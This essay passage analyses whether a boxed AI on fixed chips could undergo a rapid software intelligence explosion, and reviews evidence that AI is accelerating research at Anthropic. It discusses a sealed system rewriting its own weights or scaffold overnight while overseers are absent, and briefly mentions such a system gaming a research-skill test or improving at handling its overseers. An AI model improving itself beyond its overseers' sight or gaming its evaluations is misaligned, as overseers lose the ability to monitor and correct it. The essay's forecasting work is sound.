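Davidson and Houlden (2025), in *How Quick and Big Would a Software Intelligence Explosion Be?*, tried to put probabilities on the outcome. They imagine an AI that can replace every researcher at a company with 30 equally able copies, each thinking 30 times as fast. The number of chips stays the same, and any improvement in software increases the amount of AI research labour. Three uncertain numbers determine what happens next:

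- the initial jump in the speed of software progress, for which they allow anything from 2-fold to 32-fold
- the returns to research, *r*, from 0.4 to 3.6
- the distance to the ceiling, meaning how far software can still improve before it reaches the limits of a fixed set of chips, from 6 to 16 orders of magnitude (factors of ten)

They run many simulations with values drawn at random from these ranges. From the results, they estimate about a 60% chance that the explosion compresses more than three years of AI progress into less than one year, and about a 20% chance that it compresses more than ten years into less than one. A "year of progress" means a year at the recent pace, including the contribution of better and more numerous chips.

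These effects are large but much smaller than the boxing scenario requires. Ten years of progress in one year is an average of ten times the normal speed, so a twelve-hour night would yield about five days of ordinary progress. The pace could be well above that average for part of the year, but even at a hundred times the normal speed, a night would yield only 50 days of ordinary progress.

The ceiling is the least certain of the three inputs. Davidson and Houlden estimate it at 6 to 16 orders of magnitude, starting from the gap in learning efficiency between the first automated researcher and the human brain and adding possible gains beyond the brain's level. Training efficiency and computing power together have recently grown about tenfold a year, so each order of magnitude corresponds to about a year of progress. If the ceiling were at the bottom of the range, ten years of progress would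 be impossible, however fast the loop ran.

The part of the range beyond the brain comes from people's guesses, in interviews, about how large the gains might be. In a comment on *How Quick and Big Would a Software Intelligence Explosion Be?*, one of its authors accepts that the true uncertainty is far wider than the simulation's range, and that a wider range would put more probability on very dramatic explosions. That uncertainty also applies to the 20%. A higher ceiling lets a loop with good returns run for longer, but it doesn't shorten the first generations.

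Ord describes ceilings that might stop progress much earlier. Neural networks may be much worse than the best possible design, and an AI that began as a neural network might never reach that design. The training data may lack information about whole areas of skill, especially those people have never put into words. Efficiency is also an incomplete measure of intelligence. A system with unlimited computing power might become perfect at tasks where a program can check the answer but still do no better than people at tasks without such a check.

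### What a large gain in one night would require

The sealed eight-chip server is too small to retrain even a modest model overnight. With eight chips of the type that trained Olmo 3, it would need about fourteen years to repeat that model's main training run. Post-training alone takes far less compute, but the 4,000 chip-hours reported in *EngGPT2* would still take eight chips about three weeks.

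Having a data centre in the box removes this obstacle, but the formula for the best run length gives twelve hours only when software already doubles about every eight hours. A shorter run is always possible, but it produces a smaller gain. Overnight retraining would therefore come late in an explosion, after the overseers had spent a long time watching runs shrink from months to weeks to days.

The scenario therefore depends on improvement without retraining. Forethought lists better instructions, better use of tools, more efficient ways of running the model, and perhaps light fine-tuning (a brief further round of training that adjusts an existing network). It acknowledges that such changes could make a very fast takeoff possible but leaves them out of its calculations.

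There is good evidence that a single change of this kind can improve a system substantially. Davidson, Denain and colleagues surveyed such changes in *AI Capabilities Can Be Significantly Improved without Expensive Retraining* (2023). Most raised performance on the relevant tests as much as a fivefold increase in training computation would have, and some as much as a twentyfold increase. Any fine-tuning involved typically cost less than 1% as much as the original training. At the recent pace of tenfold a year, a factor of twenty equals about sixteen months of progress. An AI that found an overlooked improvement of that size could in principle apply it in one evening and be noticeably better by the time its overseers returned.

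But people found these improvements over several years, and many of them help only with certain tasks. Developers now build the best ones into their products, so a new model already has much of the benefit. The survey also measured one-off gains, which are much weaker evidence than a long series of gains within one network would be. Ord considers the fastest loop, in which an agent repeatedly rewrites the software around itself, known as its scaffold, in rounds that might take seconds. He expects this to bring some improvement and then stop, because the scaffold is a small part of what makes an AI good at research and the underlying network stays the same.

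Making networks more efficient to run has a similar limit. Storing each weight in 4 bits instead of 16 cuts the memory a network needs by three quarters, which makes room for more copies or faster ones, but the number of bits can be halved only twice more before reaching one.

A defender of the overnight jump needs something stronger, such as a way for a system to alter its own weights directly, with little compute, and for each change to make the next one easier to find. Ord includes systems that fine-tune their own weights among the possible feedback loops, so the idea is not far-fetched, but the timetable is demanding. To become a thousand times better in twelve hours by successive doublings, the system must complete ten rounds of 72 minutes each. In each round it would have to find an improvement, apply it, and test whether the altered network was better at research.

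## Would scarce computing power, experiments or data slow the loop?

A self-improving system has to test its improvements, and tests require computing power. Cunningham and colleagues cite an Epoch AI estimate that OpenAI used 90% of its research and development computing power in 2024 for experiments, meaning training that did not directly shape a released model, and only 10% for final training runs.

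The simple growth model leaves out the computing power needed for experiments. In the model, research effort doubles when the same chips can run twice as many AI researchers, even though each researcher then has half as much computing power for testing ideas.

### Ten times the researchers on the same chips

How much this matters depends on how well research labour can replace computing power. Let *L* be the labour, human or artificial, and *K* the computing power available for experiments. Economists often assume a Cobb–Douglas form, which raises each input to a power and multiplies the results. If both inputs matter equally, research effort is

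E = K^½ · L^½

If *K* stays the same, ten times the labour multiplies effort by √10, or about 3.2. If experiments matter twice as much as labour, the powers are ⅔ and ⅓, and the same increase in labour multiplies effort by only about 2.2. Each further tenfold increase in labour multiplies effort by the same factor again, so effort has no ceiling.

Strict complements are useful only in a fixed proportion, like buses and drivers. Effort is then

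E = min(K, L)

Suppose a laboratory has 100 researchers and just enough chips to run their experiments. Hiring another 900 researchers would add nothing, because they would have no chips on which to test their ideas.

Economists describe all such cases with one number, the elasticity of substitution, σ (unrelated to the σ in Burtsev's formula). It is 0 for strict complements and 1 for Cobb–Douglas. Above 1, the inputs are substitutes. With equal weights, the general formula is

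E = (½·K^ρ + ½·L^ρ)^(1/ρ), where ρ = (σ − 1)/σ

The table gives the number of times effort rises when labour grows and *K* stays fixed, starting from an even balance.

| σ | 10 times the labour | 1,000 times the labour | Unlimited labour |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (strict complements) | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.5 | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2 |
| 0.83 | 2.8 | 10 | 32 |
| 1 (Cobb–Douglas) | 3.2 | 32 | no limit |
| 2.58 | 4.6 | 330 | no limit |

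The row for σ = 0.5 is equivalent to Amdahl's law applied to researchers who spend half their time waiting. Davidson (2025), in *Will compute bottlenecks prevent a software intelligence explosion?*, uses the value in the next row to illustrate the objection. With that value, the formula implies that even an unlimited supply of superintelligent researchers would make software progress only about thirty times faster.

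Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, work out when an explosion can happen on a fixed stock of chips, once AI can replace human researchers:

- If σ is above 1, extra labour makes up for the missing chips, and the condition is the familiar one that *r* exceeds 1.
- If σ is exactly 1, only labour's share of the effort counts. When that share is one third, *r* has to exceed 3.
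- If σ is below 1, effort runs into a ceiling. An explosion then requires ideas to get easier to find as software improves, in which case a fixed team of humans could set one off too. Whitfill and Wu consider this fairly implausible.

A sealed data centre cannot add chips, so these conditions apply directly to the boxing scenario. At σ = 0.83, a twelve-hour night of unlimited thinking would produce at most 16 days' worth of ordinary research. The equal-weight Cobb–Douglas form sets no such limit, but doing a year of research in one night would take about 530,000 times as much labour.

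### Opposite answers from the same four companies

Whitfill and Wu tried to measure σ from the spending of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and the Chinese company DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. They had 27 observations, each covering one company in one year. Computing power became far cheaper relative to wages over this period, and if companies keep their costs down, their response to the change reveals σ:

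ln(K/L) = σ · ln(wage / price of computing power) + constant

When wages double relative to the price of computing power, for example, a company with σ = 1 uses twice as much computing power per employee, while a company with σ = 0.5 uses 1.4 times as much.

Measured this way, σ was 2.58, which makes computing power and labour strong substitutes. Whitfill and Wu then replaced raw computing power with the number of near-frontier experiments, those close in size to the training run of a leading model. As leading models grow, the same chips can run fewer such experiments. With this measure, the estimate of σ was −0.10. The model doesn't allow negative values, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero, and a value of zero would make the experiments and labour strict complements.

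The two results differ because computing power got cheaper while near-frontier experiments got more expensive, even relative to wages. Experiments became more expensive because leading models grew so fast. Over the same period, companies devoted a growing share of their spending to computing. Measured by the falling price of computing power, that suggests computing could replace labour, but measured by the rising price of experiments, it suggests companies needed it.

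Neither number is reliable. Whitfill and Wu had no direct figures for research computing, so they assumed that it was always a third of the computing power used for training, based on a press report about OpenAI in 2024. They acknowledge in a footnote that this could badly distort the second result, because it implies that the number of near-frontier experiments never changed. An input whose quantity stays constant while its price rises sharply will look like a strict complement even if it isn't one. The staff counts also include people who do no research, and many of the wage figures come from job advertisements and salary websites.

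The first result also depends on the choice of data and how the price of computing power is calculated. σ falls to 1.49 with data only from 2020 onwards, and to 0.89 with a different price calculation. Whitfill and Wu call the 0.89 estimate qualitatively similar, but by their own conditions a σ below 1 puts a ceiling on research effort. The data are not precise enough to distinguish 0.89 from 1, so they cannot show whether there is a ceiling.

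### Can cheaper or better experiments remove the bottleneck?

A researcher with more time to think can plan each experiment better and so learn more from the same chips. Critics of a low σ also argue that a company whose staff all thought ten times more slowly than real researchers would surely fall far behind. It would be a strange coincidence, they say, if faster thinking helped greatly up to the human level and hardly at all above it. A defender of the bottleneck can answer that the slow company would leave many of its chips idle, whereas real researchers keep asking for more chips.

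Past growth is also evidence against a low σ for raw computing power. The computing power used in training has grown four- to fivefold a year since 2010, according to figures that Cunningham and colleagues cite, while staff at leading laboratories has recently grown two- to threefold. If the two were strong complements, more chips should by now be nearly worthless without many more researchers, yet companies still pay enormous sums for both. This argument is weaker against the version with near-frontier experiments, because those experiments have grown along with the supply of chips.

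Another reply is that experiments need not be nearly as large as the biggest training runs. If researchers can predict the result of a full training run from a test a thousandth of the size, they can run a thousand times as many useful experiments on the same chips. Whitfill and Wu include this factor in their model and show that a fixed saving does not change the conditions for an explosion. To keep raising the limit that computing power sets on progress, AI systems would have to get steadily better at learning from small runs.

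Small training runs can mislead researchers because many improvements help only in large ones. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) cites work by Hans Gundlach and colleagues, who retrained older network designs with and without individual innovations. The researchers accounted for a 6,930-fold gain in efficiency between 2012 and 2023, but only about 2.6-fold of it was independent of training scale.

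Scarce computing power could seriously limit a system on fixed hardware. Cunningham and colleagues describe an extreme case in which each better algorithm needs a larger training run before it helps, so capability on fixed chips rises for a while and then stops. The best reply, which they also give, is that researchers may have found methods suited to ever larger runs because their supply of chips kept growing and they had little reason to look for others. An AI that had to improve itself on fixed chips would look for methods that make better use of small runs, as university laboratories do to some extent today.

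The eight-chip server from the earlier examples would be slow even for small training runs. Olmo 3's main training run took about a million chip-hours. If the boxed AI used four chips for thinking and four for experiments, one test at a thousandth of that scale would take more than ten days. In one night, it could finish one test at about a twenty-thousandth of the scale of Olmo 3's run.

Experiments that deliberately vary the inputs would give better evidence. In *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, Ho and Whitfill (2025) propose giving researchers randomly chosen computing budgets, testing improvements at several scales and measuring how much software progress comes from better data. They also show that if computing power has a two-thirds share in a Cobb–Douglas formula, the effective returns to research fall to about a third of their previous value, which is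 below 1 in their example.

Cunningham and colleagues suggest using AI workers for the extra labour in such experiments, since hiring people would cost more. An even cheaper option would be for a laboratory to ask its managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, twice the computing power, or both. Whitfill and Wu co-wrote the paper with Cunningham, and it describes their earlier findings as inconclusive.

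### How strong is the whole loop?

Inputs other than experiments could also hold back self-improvement. Cunningham and colleagues draw AI development as a network of arrows from inputs to outputs. Each arrow has an elasticity, the percentage by which the output rises when the input rises by 1%. One arrow runs from better algorithms to more capable AI, and another runs from more capable AI back to the discovery of better algorithms.

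A loop's strength is the product of the elasticities around it. If a 1% gain in algorithms raises capability by 1%, and a 1% gain in capability speeds up discovery by 0.5%, the loop has a strength of 0.5. The loop sustains its own acceleration if its strength exceeds β, which measures how quickly ideas get harder to find. Because the elasticities multiply, one low elasticity weakens the whole loop. A shortage of human judgement, data or chips (for experiments, training or running AI workers) could lower an elasticity in this way.

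They roughly calculate a 9% gain per index point, but a self-sustaining acceleration would require 15%. They therefore find that feedback is "not currently strong enough", though it appears to be strengthening. They are least certain about the effect of capability on research effort, for which they have almost no direct evidence. They expect the strength of this effect to change, since going from GPT-4 to GPT-5 raised research productivity much more than going from GPT-1 to GPT-2 had.

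In the model, more capable AI also brings in revenue, which pays for the chips and data that make the next AI more capable. With these loops, an industry could keep accelerating even if its software loop were too weak to do so alone, whereas a sealed machine has only the software loop.

Chalmers pointed out that even a strong loop might not improve every ability. One reason, according to Cunningham and colleagues, is that the abilities that produce better algorithms could improve quickly while others, which depend on scarce data, improve slowly. A boxed system might then become extraordinarily good at optimising code overnight without becoming much better at dealing with its overseers.

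### The tasks that remain

In the standard growth model, enough weak researchers can always replace a strong one. Tadepalli, of the research organisation GovAI, finds this implausible because it implies that enough first-year computer science students would do better research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's first GPT models. Tadepalli instead divides research into tasks and separates two kinds of progress. Capability is the share of tasks that AI can do, and efficiency is how much work AI does per unit of computing power on the tasks it has taken over.

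Suppose that efficiency soars while capability stands still. The automated tasks soon cost almost nothing, but people still have to do the others, which come to account for nearly all the time and expense of research. Economists call this the Baumol effect. The laboratory can move all its people to the remaining tasks, but that helps only up to a point. If AI does a share α of the tasks, with unlimited efficiency, research effort can rise by at most a factor of

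(1 − α)^(−1/(1−σ))

Here σ measures how easily one task can substitute for another. At Tadepalli's central value of 0.61, automating half the tasks allows at most a sixfold increase, and automating 90% allows at most about a 370-fold increase. If tasks can't substitute for one another at all, the limits are twofold and tenfold.

Gains in capability without gains in efficiency would not produce an explosion either. As AI learns new tasks, the same chips have to cover more of them, and the number of AI workers does not grow. An explosion therefore requires both capability and efficiency to improve fast enough, and the slower one limits its speed.

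Tadepalli estimates a return for each, comparable to *r*, and both returns must exceed 1. For efficiency, he estimates that the computing power needed for a given level of performance halves about 1.33 times a year, while research staff doubles about 1.24 times. Dividing the first rate by the second gives a return of 1.07, with a range from 0.45 to 2.52.

For capability, Tadepalli starts from the time horizon measured by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems. The time horizon is how long a skilled person needs for tasks that a model completes with a 50% success rate. It has doubled every 131 days since 2023, and Tadepalli attributes 46% of the growth to software. He calculates from the lengths of METR's test tasks that each doubling automates about 60% of the remaining research work. The resulting return is 3.45, with a range from 0.60 to 8.22.

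He then drew 200,000 random combinations of the inputs. In 49% of them, both returns exceeded 1. He stresses that the 49% figure is not the probability of an explosion, because he chose the ranges to cover the published estimates. Efficiency had the lower return in 80% of the draws, which is a more robust finding.

The capability estimate assumes that an AI able to do METR's tasks of a given length can also do all research tasks of that length, but choosing a research direction may be harder to automate than a programming exercise that takes as long. The model also leaves out computing power for experiments, and including that bottleneck could only lower the returns. Of the four efficiency estimates the model combines, the 2.6-fold gain that did not depend on scale comes closest to the case of an AI whose supply of chips never grows. Used alone, that estimate would give a return of about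 0.1.

The Baumol effect, in which tasks that AI cannot do limit the pace of research, is more severe for a boxed AI. In a laboratory, people do those tasks, so research slows but continues. If the AI is running overnight after its overseers have gone home, a single essential task that it cannot do stops the loop. The boxing scenario therefore requires full automation, which Tadepalli's model rules out by assumption.

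### Lambert's "lossy" self-improvement

*Lossy self-improvement*, a March 2026 essay by the AI researcher Nathan Lambert in his newsletter Interconnects, describes some tasks that might resist automation. Lambert agrees that AI is already improving AI, but he expects so much friction that progress will look more linear than exponential in hindsight.

Lambert's first objection is that automated research is too narrow. AI agents are good at improving one number, such as a model's error on a test set, while the best researchers make many ideas work together. He estimates that over 90% of the difficulty in post-training lies in gaining the last 1 to 3% of performance, especially without making the model worse at other things. AutoML, software that automatically searched for better network designs and settings, caused great excitement during his doctorate but never changed his job.

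Lambert also doubts that huge numbers of agents can work usefully on one problem. A researcher gains a great deal from three or four agents. Some people can direct 30 or 40, but few could think of 300 or 400 worthwhile tasks a day. Similar models also tend to come up with similar solutions.

Cunningham and colleagues report a METR test that gives this some support. The task was to speed up the training of a small language model. Each 1% improvement by human contributors cost an estimated $2,500 in labour. AI agents found their first improvements cheaply, but their progress roughly levelled off after a few thousand dollars of spending. The agents' result comes from a single run, so it shows that returns can fall quickly, but not that they usually do.

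The last source of friction is organisational. People decide which projects get expensive chips, and Lambert does not expect a company to let AI use billions of dollars' worth of them entirely by itself.

The best reply came from an Interconnects reader, who asked whether the friction is fixed or only today's bottleneck. Much of Lambert's case against large numbers of agents assumes that people supervise them, and it would be weaker if AI systems became good at choosing their own tasks. Another Interconnects reader, defending *AI 2027* against an earlier post by Lambert, estimated that the work remaining after AI masters coding would take people only about five years without AI's help. Even a threefold speed-up would cut that to twenty months. Lambert expects the lossy period to last a few years, so his argument is mainly about the near future.

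Some of this friction would disappear in a small box, because thirty-one copies would rarely get in each other's way and nobody else would compete for the chips. Narrowness would still be a problem, because the machine could pursue only goals it could measure itself. It might spend the night raising its score on a test of research skill without getting any better at research.

### Data that nobody has collected

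An AI may also lack a research skill because nobody has recorded how people do it. In July 2026, Transformer's *A data bottleneck could slow the superintelligence race* reported both sides of this argument. Tom Reed, a former GovAI researcher, says AI research takes many skills that people learn from experience, such as designing experiments, coordinating dozens of projects and running enormous computer clusters. Much of this knowledge exists only in people's heads, and some depends on studies that nobody has done yet.

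Reed imagines every employee of the chipmaker TSMC wearing a camera and explaining their work aloud. He suspects that developers would need months of recordings to begin with, that the first attempt to use them would fail, and that such delays would add several years to a takeoff. Peter McIntyre, who runs a company that builds practice environments for AI developers, reports a similar shortage. He says the work depends on a small number of experts and that rushing it produces "slop".

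Davidson expects developers to get around a shortage of training data. An AI can produce its own data wherever checking an answer is easier than finding one. For example, it can write many mathematical problems and solutions and keep only the solutions that pass a check. He also expects AI research to produce algorithms that learn from far less data. A teenager learns to drive in about 20 hours, many orders of magnitude less practice than Waymo's self-driving cars needed.

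Teenagers learning to drive show that such efficient learning is possible, but not how soon a machine could achieve it. They also have some sixteen years' experience of seeing and moving before their first lesson. Davidson's case is strongest for programming and weaker for research judgement, which has no test as quick and certain as a game of Go. Reed's estimate of several extra years is also a judgement, and nobody has measured how much experience an automated researcher would need.

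A sealed machine could still generate problems in mathematics and programming, but could not interview experts, learn from users or buy recordings. This lack of outside data may also make past software progress a poor guide to what the machine could do. Cunningham and colleagues cite an argument by the researcher Beren Millidge that most algorithmic progress is really progress in data. If he is right, estimates of *r* partly reflect data that developers collected or bought. The sealed machine would have to get any new facts about AI research from its own experiments, which would use chips it also needed for thinking.

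## How much is AI speeding up AI research now?

In June 2026, Anthropic reported that its model Claude wrote more than 80% of the code the company merged, meaning accepted into its working software. In November, METR estimated that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as they had before October 2025. The 80% figure does not mean that research now runs five times as fast, or METR's estimate that each researcher gets twice as much done, because these are different measures of AI's help with research. People use four such measures and often confuse them.

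| Measure | What it counts | Recent figure for Anthropic | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of code | How much of the accepted code AI wrote | over 80% | Whether anyone finished sooner |
| Speed on a single task | How much better or faster AI does one defined job | training code made 52 times faster | Every other job |
| Labour uplift | The factor by which AI multiplies researchers' useful work | 4 to 12, by the staff's own estimates | Time spent waiting for experiments |
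| Overall pace | How fast the models improve, compared with an earlier period | 1.9 | The cause of the change |

The share of code written by AI, the amount of useful work researchers do, and the speed at which models improve can change independently. An AI could write all of a team's code without the team finishing any sooner, if checking the code took as long as writing it used to. Researchers could do four times as much useful work while the models improved only twice as fast, because experiments still need chips. The models could also improve faster for reasons unrelated to AI assistance, such as a bigger budget for training data.

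### More code and faster code

Tom's Hardware reported the 80% share and several other figures that Anthropic released about itself days after filing to go public. No outsider had audited them. According to these figures, the typical Anthropic engineer was merging eight times as much code as in the years before 2025. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* calls this "almost certainly an overstatement of the true productivity gain", because counting lines measures quantity rather than quality.

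Kwa (2026), a researcher at METR, calculated what the eightfold figure would imply if a line of code were still worth as much as before. In all the standard economic models he tried, it would mean that coding assistants alone make Anthropic's researchers more than twice as productive. He presents this as his own opinion, and some of his colleagues disagree.

Suppose that a researcher's output depends equally on code and on everything else, such as choosing experiments and interpreting results, and that the two combine in the Cobb–Douglas form. Eight times the code then multiplies output by √8, or about 2.8. If code were useful only in fixed proportion to the other work, a researcher who used eight times as much code would have to be doing eight times as much research, so the implied gain would be larger.

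The weak point is the assumption that a new line of code is worth as much as an old one. AI may write longer code than a person would for the same job, and people may ask for programs they would once have done without. If four new lines are worth only as much as one old line, the eightfold rise amounts to a doubling, and output in the example rises by 41%.

Anthropic also tests internally how much each new model can speed up training code. Claude Opus 4 made the code about three times as fast in May 2025, and Mythos Preview, then unreleased, made it about 52 times as fast in April 2026. Claude's success rate on the company's hardest and least clearly specified coding tasks rose by 50 percentage points in six months, reaching 76% in May 2026.

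A 52-fold gain on a test does not make Anthropic's training runs 52 times cheaper, because engineers have already tuned the code for those runs, leaving much less room for improvement. The test task also suits an AI unusually well, because every attempt can be scored with a clock.

Anthropic's R&D Automation Index, published in September 2026, covers more of the research process. It estimates the share of the company's AI R&D that Claude "leads" under human supervision. The estimate rose from below 1% in February 2026 to 26% in August. These figures may be inaccurate because Anthropic used its own models to make the ratings, and a model may misjudge how much of a project it led.

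Even an accurate index would not measure the speed of research. If the 26% of work Claude leads had once taken 26% of people's time and now took none, they would finish the whole job about 1.35 times as fast, not counting any time AI saved them on the other 74%. The index is more useful for tracking how quickly work is passing from people to AI, which, according to its figures, is happening within months.

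### What developers feel and what the clock shows

People are poor judges of how much AI speeds them up. The best-known evidence is a METR trial that Becker, Rush and colleagues described in *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (2025). Sixteen experienced programmers worked through 246 tasks in large software projects they knew well. The researchers randomly allowed or barred AI tools for each task. The programmers expected AI to cut their working time by 24%, and afterwards believed it had cut it by 20%, but the tasks took 19% longer with AI.

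That result came from experts using early 2025 tools on familiar code, and it is now out of date as a measure of what AI can do. In February 2026, METR reported on a second trial with newer tools in *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design*. Developers from the first trial finished about 18% sooner with AI, though the uncertainty ranged from 38% sooner to 9% later. Newly recruited developers finished about 4% sooner, with a range from 15% sooner to 9% later.

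By then, many developers no longer wanted to work without AI, and between 30% and 50% of them said they had held back some tasks to avoid doing them without it. AI would probably have helped a great deal with those tasks, so METR thought its estimates were likely too low. The second trial therefore suggests that the 2025 slowdown is out of date, but it can't establish how large the gain has become. Neither trial included the far stronger models that Anthropic's staff were using in late 2026.

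The lesson about self-reports still matters because much of the evidence on labour uplift consists of them. In spring 2026, Anthropic's researchers estimated that Mythos Preview made them four times as productive. Cunningham and colleagues used that figure to test whether AI progress was sustaining its own acceleration. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* explains that, with a true fourfold uplift, Anthropic would be as happy to keep AI as to give it up and have all its technical staff work four times as fast, in meetings, thinking and writing as well as coding. That is a much larger gain than an engineer finishing one coding task in a quarter of the usual time, and the post calls it very unlikely.

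According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, Anthropic employees who used the company's most capable internal model in October 2026 said it made them about 12 times as productive on average, double what they had reported a few months earlier with Mythos 5. The estimates came from interviews and informal polls on Slack. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR treated the poll answers as very weak evidence, because employees put little effort into them and because speeding up individuals doesn't speed up the whole company equally.

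METR had raised similar objections before. Anthropic's February 2026 risk report relied partly on a staff survey, and METR (2026) concluded in May that the survey provided little evidence about the level of risk. It criticised the sample size and the coarseness and framing of the questions, and cited its own earlier research on how hard it is to get well-calibrated answers to such questions.

### Eleven weeks inside Anthropic

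Measuring the overall pace of progress avoids the problem of self-reports because it compares the models themselves. METR took this approach in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), published on 5 November. Its staff worked with the company's internal data from 12 August to 29 October. According to METR's summary, quoted by Zvi Mowshowitz in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, they could see the benchmark scores of unreleased models, figures on training compute and algorithmic efficiency, staff numbers, spending on AI agents and internal documents about autonomous research. METR also held about 15 interviews with key employees. In a few cases, Anthropic withheld information it considered too sensitive.

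The main public result uses the AECI, Anthropic's version of Epoch AI's capabilities index. METR found that the scores of Anthropic's models have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they did before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8.

Based on this and the other evidence, METR believes that in October 2026 Anthropic was probably improving its models' abilities on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. It would not be surprised if the true factor were closer to 1.3 or to 3. Most METR staff on the project shared the central judgement, though they had substantial disagreements.

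METR's figure depends partly on models that nobody outside Anthropic can use. Anthropic finished training three of them between July and October 2026, and METR's report calls them Model 2, Model 3 and Model 4. Anthropic's own published estimates had been lower. According to Mowshowitz, the system card for Claude Opus 5.5, which describes the model's tests and risks, put the speed-up at 1.5 or more. The card for Claude Haiku 5.5 gave 1.7. Infobae reports that METR says its figure is higher because it includes the newer, unreleased models.

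The three extra models also fall on the steeper line, which makes it less plausible that Anthropic made a single large jump with Mythos Preview and otherwise progressed at its old rate. The public models alone left that possibility open. Forecasting AI Futures' *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* gives two reasons why the jump might be temporary or smaller than it looks. Mythos seems to belong to a new, larger class of model, so it may have used more computing power than the trend would predict. Anthropic may also tune its models more heavily for its internal benchmarks than for independent ones. The extra models can't rule out such tuning, because their scores come from the company's own tests.

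Even if METR's estimate is right, a doubled pace is far from the boxing scenario. Overseers who left for twelve hours would miss what used to be a day of progress by an entire company, with its researchers and data centres.

### What is driving the acceleration?

METR had not expected to find a large acceleration. Improvements get harder to find, and AI progress depends heavily on growth in computing power, so overall progress would probably speed up sharply only if some other input grew very fast. Mowshowitz notes that the researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected AI to speed up progress by a factor of only 1.15 to 1.3 in 2026.

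METR says it is confident that growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration. Anthropic was using more compute than before, but its use had not begun to grow faster in a way that would explain the acceleration. Rodriguez, in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*, lists other possible causes, such as a hiring spree, a large new source of data or a research breakthrough. Any of these might have started the acceleration, but they don't explain why it lasted. METR thinks that causes other than AI probably played a large part in late 2025 and that AI's contribution has grown since. Its best guess, which it calls highly uncertain, is that AI now accounts for about 80% of the acceleration.

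This is 80% of the *increase* in pace, not 80% of all progress. If the old pace was 1 and the new pace is 2, AI accounts for 0.8 of the increase. Without AI, Anthropic would progress at 1.2 times its old pace, so AI makes its progress about 1.7 times as fast (2/1.2).

A rough calculation shows how much labour uplift that would take. Suppose that half of Anthropic's earlier progress came from growth in training compute and half from better methods. Compute has continued on its old course, so the methods must now improve three times as fast to double the total:

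0.5 + 3 × 0.5 = 2

On METR's 80% guess, methods would improve 1.4 times as fast without AI, since 0.5 + 1.4 × 0.5 = 1.2. AI therefore speeds up the improvement of methods by a factor of 3/1.4, or about 2.1. If progress in methods is proportional to research effort, and labour and experiments matter equally in the Cobb–Douglas form, this speedup requires (3/1.4)², or about 4.6, times as much labour. It would require 2.1 times as much if only labour mattered, and nearly ten times as much if experiments mattered twice as much as labour.

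On these assumptions, a doubled pace is compatible with a labour uplift of about 2 to 10. The staff's answer of 12 is above that range but not implausible. The calculation can't establish the true uplift, but it shows how researchers could honestly report enormous gains even though their company's models improve only twice as fast.

Anthropic's staff told METR that AI speeds up research mainly by assisting people rather than working fully on its own. METR saw some signs that fully autonomous contributions would soon play a larger role. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish said the report concluded that AI can't yet make the most important contributions to model training by itself (quoted in ETV Bharat, *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls*, 2026).

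METR also looked for bottlenecks that might stop progress over the next twelve months, and found no evidence of a major one in algorithms, training compute, compute for experiments or data. This is one of the weaker findings, because METR's view changed several times as it received more detailed information, and it says it isn't confident in its current assessment. METR was also studying a company that can keep buying chips and data, so we can infer little from this finding about a system with a fixed supply.

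### Reasons to doubt the doubling

The public can check very little of this. METR gave Anthropic a report of about 100 pages, and Anthropic had the right to remove any non-public information before publication. METR says Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Anthropic's stated reason was that the material could help other AI developers move faster. METR could freely state its highest-level conclusions and disclose whether its findings depended on the redacted passages, which they did.

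McCandlish accepted that the redactions make METR's work harder to check. He argued that explaining exactly what drives the speed-up would reveal commercially sensitive information and give competitors a roadmap, worsening the risks that concern METR. This is a reasonable argument for keeping the methods secret, but it leaves outsiders with only part of the evidence for the conclusion. METR acknowledges that the public has to rely on its judgement far more than would be ideal, according to *Die Entwicklung der KI schreitet immer schneller voran*, uncutnews.ch's German version of METR's summary. Researchers at both organisations were also very uncertain about how to combine the evidence, much of which had several plausible interpretations.

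METR is somewhat independent of Anthropic. KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says* reports that METR is funded by donations and accepts no payment for its evaluations, although AI companies give it free access to their models. METR also published criticism that Anthropic is unlikely to have welcomed just before its stock market listing.

A larger difficulty is that the index could overstate how fast the models are becoming better AI researchers. In *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*, Chan and Huamani report METR's warning that the acceleration may be limited to tasks that a program or a language model can grade. Developers can train a model directly on such tasks. Models may be improving more slowly at "messy" work that has no clear test of success, such as choosing a research direction.

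The ratio of 1.9 also depends on the starting period. It can result from a fast recent year or from slow earlier ones, and METR says Anthropic's growth between 2023 and 2025 may have been unusually low. Anthropic's models used to trail OpenAI's on Epoch AI's public index, but by November 2026 the two companies' best models were about level. A company closing a gap can temporarily improve faster than the frontier. In his review of a later OpenAI system card, Mowshowitz sees at least some chance that the change in Anthropic's trend comes from catching up, with more resources and a shift of focus.

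METR could also have underestimated the acceleration. Some growth rates had recently risen further, and the AECI has sometimes understated how much a model's real-world effects grew. Automating more research tasks could raise the pace again. Some acceleration at Anthropic is likely, and AI is the best explanation offered so far for most of it. The evidence supports "about twice" only as a central guess for one company's performance on tasks with clear answers.

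### Anthropic's line at a factor of two

The exact number matters because Anthropic has attached a commitment to it. Its Responsible Scaling Policy sets out which safety measures the company will take as its models become more capable. According to Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, the version in force since July 2026 has a threshold called "dramatically accelerated progress due to AI", with two conditions:

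- Anthropic observes or expects overall progress in capabilities at twice the fastest rate it had sustained before AI contributed much to AI R&D.
- The acceleration is plausibly due to AI automating that work, rather than to faster growth in compute or other inputs.

According to Rodriguez, the company plans to make its models harder to steal and monitor everything in its own AI development by the time it reaches the threshold.

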